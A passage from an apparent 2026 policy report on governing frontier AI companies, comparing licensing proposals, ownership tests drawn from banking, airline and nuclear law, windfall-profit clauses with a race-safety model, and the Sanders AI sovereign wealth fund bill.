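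A court hearing is a reasonable protection against a president who wants to punish a company, and Amodei had asked for some such protection. But the draft goes further by requiring the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that it does not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the part that overrides state laws. The draft regulates models and developers but includes no test for owners.

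The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments about how companies run themselves. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January. The Accord applies to operators and does not require models to be approved or owners to pass a test.

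| Proposal | Models | Operators | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's scheme | Compulsory tests; the government can block or reverse release | Security standards and incident reports | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Commerce Secretary can suspend one in an emergency | Reports, safety plans, audits and verification, by size | No test, but affiliates' money counts towards the size tiers |
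| Anthropic's draft | A federal court can block one | Evaluations and security rules | No test |
| White House Accord | No approval needed | Safety teams, auditors, control standards and board reviews | No test |

The administration has also been running a stricter system than the Accord. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it "de facto" model licensing and notes that the government had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put this practice into law. But the executive order behind the practice, which Trump signed in June, explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). A company that waits for approval under an unpublished framework cannot easily prove that officials treated it worse than a rival.

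### How other industries vet their owners

Amodei borrows the FAA's certification of aircraft and airlines from American aviation law, but not the checks on who owns the airlines, which the FAA's parent, the Department of Transportation, carries out. Banks and nuclear reactors also have ownership tests, and each kind of test would affect an AI company differently.

American bank regulators require 60 days' notice from anyone who wants to acquire 25% or more of any class of a bank's voting shares, and for a listed bank they presume control at 10%. They examine the buyer's finances, competence, experience and integrity, and can block the purchase. European regulators assess buyers at 10% and again at 20%, 30% and 50%. Governments screen buyers partly because they insure deposits, so taxpayers may have to cover a reckless owner's losses. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that could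 cause more damage than it could pay for.

At Anthropic, a test modelled on the American one would cover the founders' company, which has 50.1% of the general votes, and presumably the trustees who may choose most of the board. It would also cover a fund that bought a tenth of the Class A shares, even though the fund would have only about 5% of the general votes. It would not cover a customer running a million agents.

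An owner's fitness would be hard to define. Bank regulators can check for fraud convictions, bad debts and earlier bank failures. A regulator of AI owners could look for poor security, concealed incidents or secret obligations to a foreign state, but almost nobody has a long record of controlling this technology. With so little evidence of integrity to examine, the regulator might easily end up judging owners by whether they get along with the president.

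Airline law is easier to apply because the test is mostly a count of votes. American citizens must hold at least 75% of an airline's voting shares and actually control it. The president and two thirds of the directors and managing officers must also be citizens. Foreigners can hold a larger share of the profits than of the votes. The Department of Transportation has allowed total foreign stakes of up to 49% when the investors' countries have open aviation agreements with the United States. In a company worth $1.5 trillion, that stake would be worth $735 billion. Foreigners could buy about half of Anthropic's Class A shares before reaching a quarter of the general votes. Several American airlines enforce the cap by keeping a register of foreign shares and suspending votes above the limit, and a listed AI company could do the same.

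Regulators also consider foreign influence beyond share ownership. In 2007 the Department of Transportation cleared Virgin America to fly only after the airline reorganised its financing and agreed to replace its chief executive, because officials thought Richard Branson's British group had too much influence over it. An AI company could depend just as heavily on a foreign lender or chip supplier that owned none of its shares.

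An airline-style cap would suit a government willing to share AI income abroad but unwilling to share control. It would rule out the more ambitious form of open global investment, in which foreign shareholders and governments get enough power to protect themselves.

Reactor law is stricter. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the regulator to license a company that it has reason to believe is "owned, controlled, or dominated" by foreigners. In 2012 a licensing board ruled out a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland because EDF, the French utility, owned all of the applicant. Congress relaxed the ban in 2024. Owners from India and from most members of the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies, may now qualify if the regulator finds no danger to security or safety. Under a similar rule for AI, a Japanese pension fund or a German company could take control of an American developer if the regulator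 made the same finding, but a Chinese state fund could not.

The United States already has a weaker general test. A committee of federal agencies can review a foreign buyer's bid for control of an American company, and the president can block the deal. But the committee reviews only foreign buyers, so it can't assess whether an American billionaire should control the most capable AI agents.

### How the United States let private owners into nuclear power

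Nuclear power is a useful precedent because the US government tried several forms of ownership within twenty years. It began with a monopoly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly every plant that made it. Companies still did much of the work under contract. Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge, and General Electric ran the reactors at Hanford.

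The monopoly was possible because the government had already paid for everything during the war and had no private reactor owners to compensate or customers to upset. Many American officials also believed that secrecy would keep other countries from getting the bomb for years.

That belief did not last. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain did in 1952. By then an experimental reactor in Idaho had produced electricity, and manufacturers and utilities wanted to enter the business. President Eisenhower also wanted to offer peaceful reactors to friendly countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1954 Congress let private companies build and own reactors under licence. The Commission kept ownership of the uranium fuel and leased it to the companies.

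Permission alone did not attract much investment. Utilities and their suppliers feared that one accident would bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. Private ownership of reactors thus depended on the public taking most of the risk of a very large accident. AI investors may one day ask for similar protection.

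Private ownership of the fuel became legal in 1964, for more practical reasons. The Commission had more enriched uranium than the armed forces needed, and President Johnson had announced a 25% cut in production that January. A New Jersey utility had just ordered a reactor because it expected nuclear power to be cheaper than coal, so it was harder to argue that the industry still needed leased fuel. After ten years of tracking material in private hands, officials also no longer needed to own it to know where it was. Utilities had until 1973 to switch from leasing to owning. The government kept the enrichment plants until 1998, and the Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it in 1974.

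AI companies, unlike the nuclear industry in 1946, are starting out in private hands. A government that wanted 1946-style public ownership would have to buy or seize firms that private investors have already paid for. The 1964 arrangement is easier to copy. It combined private owners, licensed operators, close accounting for dangerous material, and a public monopoly over enrichment plants. The accounting would be hard to apply to a model's weights, because someone can copy them without leaving the owner short, as the theft of enriched uranium would. Chips are much more like uranium, since a stolen chip is missing from the owner's stock. A government that wants nuclear-style control would therefore do better to license large holdings of chips than to try to track every file.

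### Copies, thresholds and incumbents

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's licence or data centre. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but one copy might run on a few dozen, so a limit on chips that covers every large training run might not cover the thief. Security rules reduce the chance of theft, and the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report thefts. A limit on chips would also restrict how many agents the thief could run at once. Someone with a hundred chips could do serious damage, but would have to buy or rent many more to run an economy-sized workforce of agents.

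Developers who publish their weights are a harder problem, because they deliberately give everyone a copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing weights counts as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, which gives an official some chance to act before release, while an order to the developer can still work. But Chinese developers publish many of the best open models, and an American regulator cannot stop them from training or releasing models.

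Since open models trail the best closed ones by only some months, a release licence would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities. The delay would still have some value, because hospitals and power companies could use it to repair software before attackers got the same tools. The government could also forbid American data centres to host unlicensed models. This would not stop anyone from running them on servers in China, but it would make large commercial use in the United States difficult.

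Thresholds based on computing power become outdated as developers find ways to build equally capable models with less computing. If the operations needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2026 would take 0.75 × 10^26 in 2028. It would then fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 but be just as dangerous. The July text lets the responsible official raise the threshold but not lower it. The size tiers don't solve this, because they apply only to companies that have crossed the computing threshold at least once. A company could spend $20 billion on AI and have no obligations under the Act if each of its models stayed below the threshold.

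The drafters let the official only raise the limit so that small companies could be spared as cheaper chips bring more of them to 10^26. But an official who could also lower it could deal with both problems. Congress could also cover any developer that spends above a certain amount, whatever its models' size, or any model that does well on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's draft has a broader version of the same weakness. Hashim finds that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

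Large companies can also benefit from rules they find annoying. An audit that costs $20 million is 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a good answer to this, and Jay Obernolte's office says they let smaller innovators spend their time building technology. A release licence is more of a threat to newcomers. If approval takes six months, an established developer can keep selling its last model while it waits, but a new company with one model has nothing to sell. Fixed deadlines for decisions would help, as would barring the regulator from limiting the number of licences.

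Owner tests protect a different group of incumbents, the people already in control. A bank's managers can hope that the regulator will reject a hostile bidder, and AI founders could hope for the same. A test only for new buyers would leave today's founders unexamined and make them harder to replace. To avoid this, the government would have to test existing owners too and be ready to force a sale if one fails.

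## Claims on extraordinary AI profits

A licensed owner can still keep all the profits. A windfall claim would take part of the largest profits without changing who controls the company. The most developed version is a contract that a developer would sign voluntarily, years before earning such profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) define a windfall roughly as annual profit, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product, the combined output of every country. They found no company that had ever earned that much, and only a transformative advance in AI seems likely to make it possible.

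EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* traces the idea of sharing extraordinary profits to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom suggested that a company could pay its shareholders as usual from profits up to, say, $1 trillion a year and share anything above that among all people. Signing such a commitment would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly any company expected to earn so much. States could make a similar promise in case one country's output ever exceeded 90% of the world's.

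### How much a company would owe

O’Keefe and colleagues replace Bostrom's single ceiling with brackets, like those of an income tax. In the table, *p* is a company's annual profit as a percentage of gross world product, and the dollar amounts assume a world product of roughly $120 trillion.

| Profit (*p*) | In 2026 dollars | Rate on profit within the bracket | Total owed, as % of gross world product |
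|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Up to $120 billion | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1) |
| 1 to 10 | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | 0.009 + 0.20 × (*p* − 1) |
| Over 10 | Over $12 trillion | 50% | 1.809 + 0.50 × (*p* − 10) |

A company whose profit equalled 2% of gross world product would owe 0.209% of gross world product (0.009% + 0.20 × 1%). In dollars, it would give away about $251 billion of its $2.4 trillion profit, a little over 10%.

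The total owed rises smoothly with profits, so a company always keeps more by earning more. The thresholds grow with the world economy, which matters if AI makes that economy much larger. The 1% bracket would bring in little money, but it would give everyone practice. A company that had already made small payments would also find it harder to argue later that it never meant to be bound. These rates are only an illustration.

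Anthropic and OpenAI are far below the thresholds. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion that quarter, and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's was $10 billion. At those rates, their combined annual revenue would be $108 billion. Both made operating losses, and even if they merged and had no costs, they would still owe nothing.

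The gap is narrowing quickly, though. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow nearly eighteenfold to equal 1% of gross world product, and it had grown twelvefold in the previous year. Its profit would take longer to reach that level, if it ever did. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is already closer because the clause would count all its profits, including those from advertising. It reported net income of about $132 billion for 2025, enough to put it in the clause's 1% bracket.

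### Why directors could sign

O’Keefe and colleagues argue that directors of a Delaware company could lawfully promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, despite their duty to run the company for its shareholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts usually defer to directors' business judgement and allow charitable gifts of a reasonable size. The courts use the federal limit on tax-deductible corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. In the one Delaware case on the point, the court approved a gift to a museum that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

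A windfall payment could exceed those figures, but the paper argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. It compares the promise to share options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

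In one worked example of a windfall clause, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. If those payments were certain, they would be worth about $65 billion in 2019, discounted at 10% a year. Because the chance is only 1%, the expected cost is about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

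The argument was stronger in 2020 than it is now. If the same payments began in 2035 and the chance of owing them were 10%, their expected cost in 2026 would be about $189 billion, which no board could treat as an ordinary donation. *The Windfall Clause* warned that companies would become less willing to sign as a windfall became more likely. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, would have more freedom to sign anyway, though shareholders would normally have three years after the signing to challenge the decision.

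In return, a company might get public goodwill, easier recruitment and some protection from seizure. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused because accepting it would have drawn attention to the size of the profits. An AI company that signed early would at least not have to explain a sudden gift.

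### Who would hold the money

O’Keefe and colleagues want the receiving body to be effective, accountable, legitimate in the eyes of the public and acceptable to the companies. They sketch three designs, and a clause could combine them:

- A grant-making fund run by experts from different countries. Several managers would have to approve each grant, none could favour their own country, and no country could receive more than a set amount.
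- A trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Its trustees would owe them the legal duties that trustees ordinarily owe.
- An oversight board that gives money to specialist teams, with seats for governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

Charities are often poorly supervised, because usually only a state's attorney general can sue their managers for misusing funds. Under one proposal, the grant-making fund's charter would give an outside group the right to inspect its work and sue it. The receiving bodies would also be spread across several stable countries, so that no single government could seize all the money.

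The company's own managers might end up controlling the windfall money. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that a duty to benefit humanity is too vague to restrain a chief executive. A founder who owned 10% of the company might then decide how half its profits are spent, at the expense of pension funds and other ordinary investors. In a comment on the article, Ben West points out that all three designs pay a body outside the company's control. Larks replies that no company known to have made such a promise had set up a binding trust, and that managers would have great influence over the details. The simplest remedy is to name the recipients in the contract before anyone knows which company will win.

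### Ways out of the promise

A company could try to book its profits in an affiliate that never signed the contract. This is probably the easiest trick to prevent, because the contract can bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they are. The company also could not lawfully pay everything out in dividends first, since dividends have to come from what remains after its debts.

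Spending on growth is harder to police. A developer could put all its income into research and rented computing power and report no profit for years while its shares rose in value. The paper leaves open how to let companies reinvest sensibly without making evasion easy. It suggests basing the payments on market value instead, since managers can't push that down without angering shareholders. Anthropic, at its share-sale price of about $1.5 trillion, was worth more than 1% of gross world product despite its losses. But a company whose payments were based on market value might owe money it did not have.

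A signatory could also sell its best model to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain nothing unless the buyer paid at least the model's full value. That works if the reported price reflects the model's real value. But if the main shareholders privately expect a windfall, they could exchange the model for shares in the buyer that go straight to them. The official price could be low, and they would still receive the later profits through those shares.

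The receiving body could sue, but its remedy under English law would be poor, and other common-law countries are broadly similar on this point. Courts usually award money for a broken contract. They value a lost chance by how likely it was, and award nothing for it if it was merely speculative. If a windfall would bring the body $500 billion and the judge puts the chance of one at 5%, the damages would be $25 billion. If the windfall then came, breaking the promise would have saved the company $475 billion.

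A court can instead order a company to do what it promised. But English judges seldom do so when compensation seems adequate, and they won't enforce a promise this way if the other side gave nothing in return for it. They also won't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. The contract could give the recipient duties, such as publicising the gifts, so that the promise isn't one-sided. It could also let a panel of experts estimate the lost profits, although the company would press for experts who doubted that AI would ever be so profitable.

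The fix most likely to work is to promise shares instead of cash. English courts treat some kinds of shares as irreplaceable, so they are more likely to order a company to hand over a special class of shares that nobody can buy elsewhere. One version O'Keefe and colleagues consider is a bond that converts into non-voting shares once profits reach the agreed level.

### Investors who prefer companies that have not signed

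O'Keefe and colleagues also use shares to address investors' likely objection to the clause. An investor choosing between two equally promising companies will prefer the one that has not promised away a fifth of its largest profits. If more public-spirited companies are more likely to sign, the clause could help their rivals win. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern and propose that the company pay the receiving body in shares and sell new investors a preferred class with a better claim on the windfall.

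Paying the claim in shares costs a company as much as paying it in cash. A company that hands over $1 billion of shares can spend $1 billion buying back others, which leaves it where it would be if it had paid cash. Exempting new investors would make it easier to raise money but would weaken the claim. If a company has 80 shares when it signs and then issues 10 exempt ones, a 50% claim on the original shares covers only 44.4% of the profits. After several funding rounds and years of paying staff in new shares, the claim might cover 1%.

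The company could issue shares to the receiving body on the day of signing, when they were worth very little, and put them in a trust. The shares would need protection from dilution, at new investors' expense. No arrangement can fully protect both the public's claim and new investors, because both are paid from the same profits.

### Leike's objection

The AI safety researcher Jan Leike wrote a critique of the clause in 2020, which Cullen O'Keefe, the clause's lead author, later posted on a forum as *Jan Leike* (Cullen, 2022). Leike imagines a company that has signed the clause and now makes $11 trillion a year. It could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. Its opponents would be relying on a contract written long before on a budget of perhaps $10 million, a millionth of what the company could spend.

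Leike looked for lawsuits in which one side outspent the other by nearly a million to one. American states spent more than $8 billion in legal fees to win $206 billion from tobacco companies, but the companies would have had to spend less than $8,000 on their defence to match that ratio. In Britain, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two campaigners, who spent about £30,000 over ten years and largely lost. Even that ratio was below a thousand to one, so these cases give no evidence that courts could cope with a million to one.

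The $10 trillion figure is consistent with Bostrom's original ceiling, above which a company would give away all further profits. Under the brackets, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2 trillion, which reduces the ratio to 200,000 to one. That is still far outside anything courts have dealt with.

Richard Ngo noted that the recipients would also have trillions of dollars at stake and could spend heavily, if they could raise the money. Brad West suggested that extra lawyers add less and less once a company has hired the best ones. O'Keefe replied that the contract should name one or a few recipients and make the company pay their legal costs. It could also restrict where the company may be based. Best of all, the claim could be a tradable security, which would give banks and pension funds that bought it their own reasons to sue.

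These are good answers to a legal attack, but they would do less against a company that bribed or threatened judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues take that danger seriously and suggest giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court, though the company itself would have to provide that access.

### How the clause could make a race safer

A company has less reason to cut corners on safety if losing the AI race would hurt it less. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, test this with a mathematical model adapted from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016).

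The players are companies racing to build transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0.5, a company considers losing to a rival half as bad as a disaster.

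When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Now suppose every company promises to give away a share *t* of the prize. Companies may dislike the recipients too, and *d* measures that dislike on the same scale. The clause changes the enmity that matters for safety to:

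*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *t* × *d*)

If they pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 even though it gives away half the prize, because it is much more likely to survive to collect the rest. The loser's expected payoff also rises, from 0.20 to 0.47. A pledge of about 65% would remove the risk of disaster.

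Companies would often gain by signing the clause before they knew who was ahead. In the model's standard case, with two companies, a maximum capability of 2 and enmity of 0.5, the average risk of disaster without a clause is 23%. Both companies would be better off pledging the entire prize if *d* was no more than about 0.4. They gain more when they have more competitors, are closer in capability or dislike losing more. A company that learned it was ahead would rarely want to abandon the clause, though it might want a smaller pledge.

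The windfall clause fails if companies dislike its recipients nearly as much as they dislike a disaster. If the leading company is already far enough ahead to be completely safe, the clause costs it money without making it any safer. Bova and colleagues assume that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so a single Chinese or American developer could block it. They also assume that the winner will honour its promise and that a disaster would hurt all the companies equally.

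When profits equal 2% of gross world product, the 2020 brackets take about 10% of them. In the example above, a 10% pledge would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.44. The model therefore supports a much larger pledge than the one justified as cheap in the legal argument.

A windfall clause's effect on the race also depends on who chooses the recipients. If the winner's chief executive can spend the money on favourite causes, the winner loses nothing by giving it away, and its rivals may dislike those causes as much as they dislike the winner. Under those assumptions, every company's payoff in the model is the same as with no clause. Larks expects the race to get worse, because the clause would give the executive more money to spend. Choosing recipients that all the companies had accepted in advance would avoid this.

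### Windfall taxes and the Windfall Trust

A windfall tax would bind every company within a government's reach, including those that had not signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax has more democratic legitimacy and might be easier to enforce, and they do not mean the clause to replace one. But a company can sign the clause without waiting for a legislature. The clause can also send money abroad, whereas a tax mainly benefits citizens of the country that collects it. This difference matters to nearly everyone outside the United States, because the richest AI companies are mostly American.

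Larks points out that a company subject to both the windfall clause and a windfall tax could owe more than 100% of its additional profit. This is because the clause counts profit before tax, and American companies can deduct only a limited amount for gifts. For example, a company that owed 50% in the clause's top bracket and a 60% windfall tax with no deduction would pay $1.10 on each extra dollar it earned. Basing the clause on profit after tax would solve this. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest letting an independent body decide when a well-designed tax should replace payments under the clause.

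In 1997 Britain imposed a windfall tax on utilities that an earlier government had sold too cheaply. The government multiplied each company's average annual profit in the first four years after the sale by nine, subtracted the sale price and took 23% of the difference. The tax raised about £5.2 billion. The companies could not hide profits they had already reported. The same method would collect nothing from AI developers that have so far made losses.

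This may be why many recent American proposals don't wait for large profits. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a windfall profits tax alongside taxes on revenue, data centres, chips and tokens, without recommending any one approach. Some progressives in Congress favour taxing tokens or the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would use a token tax to pay for housing construction, infrastructure and care work. A 5% token tax would add $120 to the insurance broker's $2,400 bill if the developer passed it on, even in a year when the developer lost money. A token tax is therefore a more dependable source of revenue, but it isn't aimed at extraordinary gains.

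In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute began turning the 2020 idea of a trust for everyone into a separate non-profit. *The Windfall Trust*, published by the institute, describes a fund in which every person would have a share. It would pay the poorest first and eventually give everyone a minimum income. The institute had studied how such a fund might invest, be governed and make payments, but the fund still needed companies to contribute money. OpenAI's former cap on its investors' returns was probably the closest a leading developer came to promising such contributions.

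The new organisation has since given much of its attention to governments. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* collects policies for job losses and other economic disruption, and the Trust plans to help individual countries prepare. OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a tax paid in AI companies' shares and that President Trump is exploring voluntary government stakes. Either approach could give Americans part of a windfall, but the Trust warns that both would raise questions about inequality between countries.

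## Public shares in AI companies

Public equity means company shares that a government or public fund holds. These shares have value as soon as somebody will buy them, whereas a windfall claim pays nothing until a company reports enormous profits. Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have all taken an interest in public equity, but they differ widely on the amount. Sanders wants half of every large AI company, while OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving up a 5% stake.

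### Two reasons for public shares

Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that the public has already earned its half by supplying what the models learned from. "The foundation of AI is based on the collective knowledge of humanity," he says in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, lists books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research and conversations as public contributions. It calls AI a "public resource" and cites Alaska, which invests part of its oil income in a state fund and pays residents a yearly dividend.

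Alaska had a simpler claim, because the state owned the land before anyone drilled. The material in a training set has millions of owners, and some of them would rather be paid individually. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, about a thousandth of what the company was worth at its listing. A Nigerian novelist whose work helped train a model has as good a claim as an American one, but Sanders's fund would pay only people in the United States. The companies also supplied the chips, the researchers and the money, and there is no way to work out from the history of the data whether their part was worth half or some other share.

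The other justification is that shares capture growth that a profits tax may miss. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* quotes a June speech in which Sanders called the stock "far more valuable" than the profits. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion spends all its income on chips and research for five years and grows to $3 trillion. A profits tax would collect nothing in that time, but a fund with 5% of the shares would gain $100 billion. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* extends the argument to the longer run: as machines do more of the work, income goes to those who "own the robots", so more people need to own some.

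This second argument would be just as strong if the government bought its shares at the market price. Only the first is a reason for the public to get them for nothing. Someone who accepts the second and rejects the first ought to favour a fund that buys AI shares with borrowed money or taxes, and that fund would lose money if their price collapsed. Sanders's office says that under the bill "the companies would bear the losses", which is true in that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares. But people who had come to rely on the yearly payment would still receive less.

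### What companies would hand over under the Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. An official summary of the same name describes a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, but the bill's text is broader in several places.

The tax covers any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment for them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. That training threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and the Treasury must adjust it every year as training becomes more efficient. Gross receipts are sales before costs, so a company that loses money still owes the tax. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a libertarian critique, calls the choice of gross receipts "savvy".

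A threshold of $200 million in sales is low for a rule aimed at the "largest" companies. Anthropic takes in that much about every day. The threshold also gives companies just below it a reason to turn away sales, because a maker of warehouse robots with $201 million in sales would owe half its shares, while a rival with $199 million would owe none. The windfall clause avoids this problem by using rising brackets.

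Companies that also have businesses outside AI would first have to split up. The Federal Trade Commission would give them 90 days, although AT&T took two years to break itself up in the 1980s. Alphabet, for example, would have to separate its Gemini models and AI data centres from YouTube. The text goes further than the summary by forbidding any business outside AI to hold an AI company, which would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI. Read literally, this ban might even stop an insurer from owning Nvidia shares. The timing of the tax is also unclear, because under one clause a company owes nothing until the separation is complete, while the next imposes the tax at the deadline if that comes first.

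The company then pays in new shares. A firm with 100 shares issues 100 more and gives them all to the fund, which then has 100 out of 200. The general rule, for a public fraction *s*, is:

new shares = existing shares × *s* / (1 − *s*)

To give the public 5%, the firm would issue about 5.3 shares, because 5.3 is 5% of 105.3. The firm receives no money for the new shares, so each old share loses half its value if the public gets 50%, and 5% if the public gets 5%. With a 50% public stake, a founder with 20 of the original 100 shares still has 20, but they are now 10% of the company instead of 20%. American Action Forum's critical analysis, *An End to AI Competition*, notes that companies can't use existing shares to pay. A company that underpays would owe enough new shares to bring the public's stake to 60%, or 150 for every 100 original shares.

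The tax is also less of a one-time event than the summary suggests, because whenever the company later issues shares, including to its staff, it must issue an equal number to the fund. This keeps the public's stake at 50% but makes raising money expensive. If a company worth $200 billion sold $10 billion of new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free, which would shift about $5 billion of value from the earlier private shareholders to the fund.

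AI companies would find it hard to avoid the tax by moving abroad. American tax law already treats a foreign parent company as American if it takes over an American company and the old shareholders own at least 80% of it afterwards. For AI companies, the bill lowers this threshold to anything over 50%. It also covers a company still managed mainly from the United States if at least a quarter of its staff, payroll, assets or income is there. The summary leaves out an exception for companies with substantial business in their new home country. The rule would not cover engineers who resign and start a new company in London. It is also unclear from the text whether foreign companies, such as Taiwan's chipmakers, owe the tax at all. The tax applies to "any corporation or partnership", but a rule against leaving would be pointless if foreign companies had to pay anyway.

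### Who would vote the public's shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate its seven members for five-year terms, and the Senate would confirm them. Under the text, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four seats, including the chair, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. They would have to consult committee leaders from both parties for five of the seats. The summary describes the lists as bipartisan. No more than four members could belong to one party. Separate seats would go to people with backgrounds in labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. Members could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

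The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It would choose as many directors at each company as its shares allow. Those directors could put the five goals ahead of the company's earnings, and no shareholder could sue them for it.

With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a proposal but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. Many small shareholders don't vote, however. If the owners of a fifth of the private shares didn't vote, the commission would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%, and would win. It could therefore run a widely held company but might face a deadlock at one with a few determined owners.

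The bill would take half of every class of share, so founders could not satisfy it with shares that carry few votes. At Anthropic, the commission would receive a second Class F share, and the founders' 50.1% of the general votes would presumably fall to about 25%. The commission would also get half of the Class T shares, which elect most of the board, so it and the trustees would have to agree on candidates to fill those seats.

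Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, but one clause could make that harder. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. This sensibly guards against price-fixing by a common owner. But if the commission voted for OpenAI and Anthropic to pause training at the same time, either company's other shareholders could argue that it had broken the rule. The commission could perhaps slow each company for separate reasons, but that is harder when each fears losing ground to the other.

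### What the fund would pay

According to the summary, the fund would pay a yearly dividend of 5% of its value. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, the dividend would total $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. Half stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would together be worth less than $1.4 trillion, even at the highest valuation OpenAI is now seeking, so most of the $7 trillion would have to come from chipmakers, data-centre companies and the AI divisions of other large firms.

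The text authorises Congress to appropriate up to 5% each year, after the fund's costs, for direct payments and for services such as health care, education and housing. It does not guarantee anyone a payment, because Congress could spend the whole amount on services or appropriate nothing.

Finding the cash is a bigger difficulty. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares, and few young AI companies pay dividends. Large American companies pay out a little over 1% of their market value in dividends each year. At 1.2%, the fund would receive $84 billion, enough for about $250 a person. The commission could sell shares to make up the difference, but if it sold 5% of them every year, the public's half would fall to about 30% after ten years, whatever happened to the share price. It could borrow against the shares for a while. Otherwise it would have to make the companies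 pay much larger dividends, which would leave them less money for the research and chips that are supposed to make them grow.

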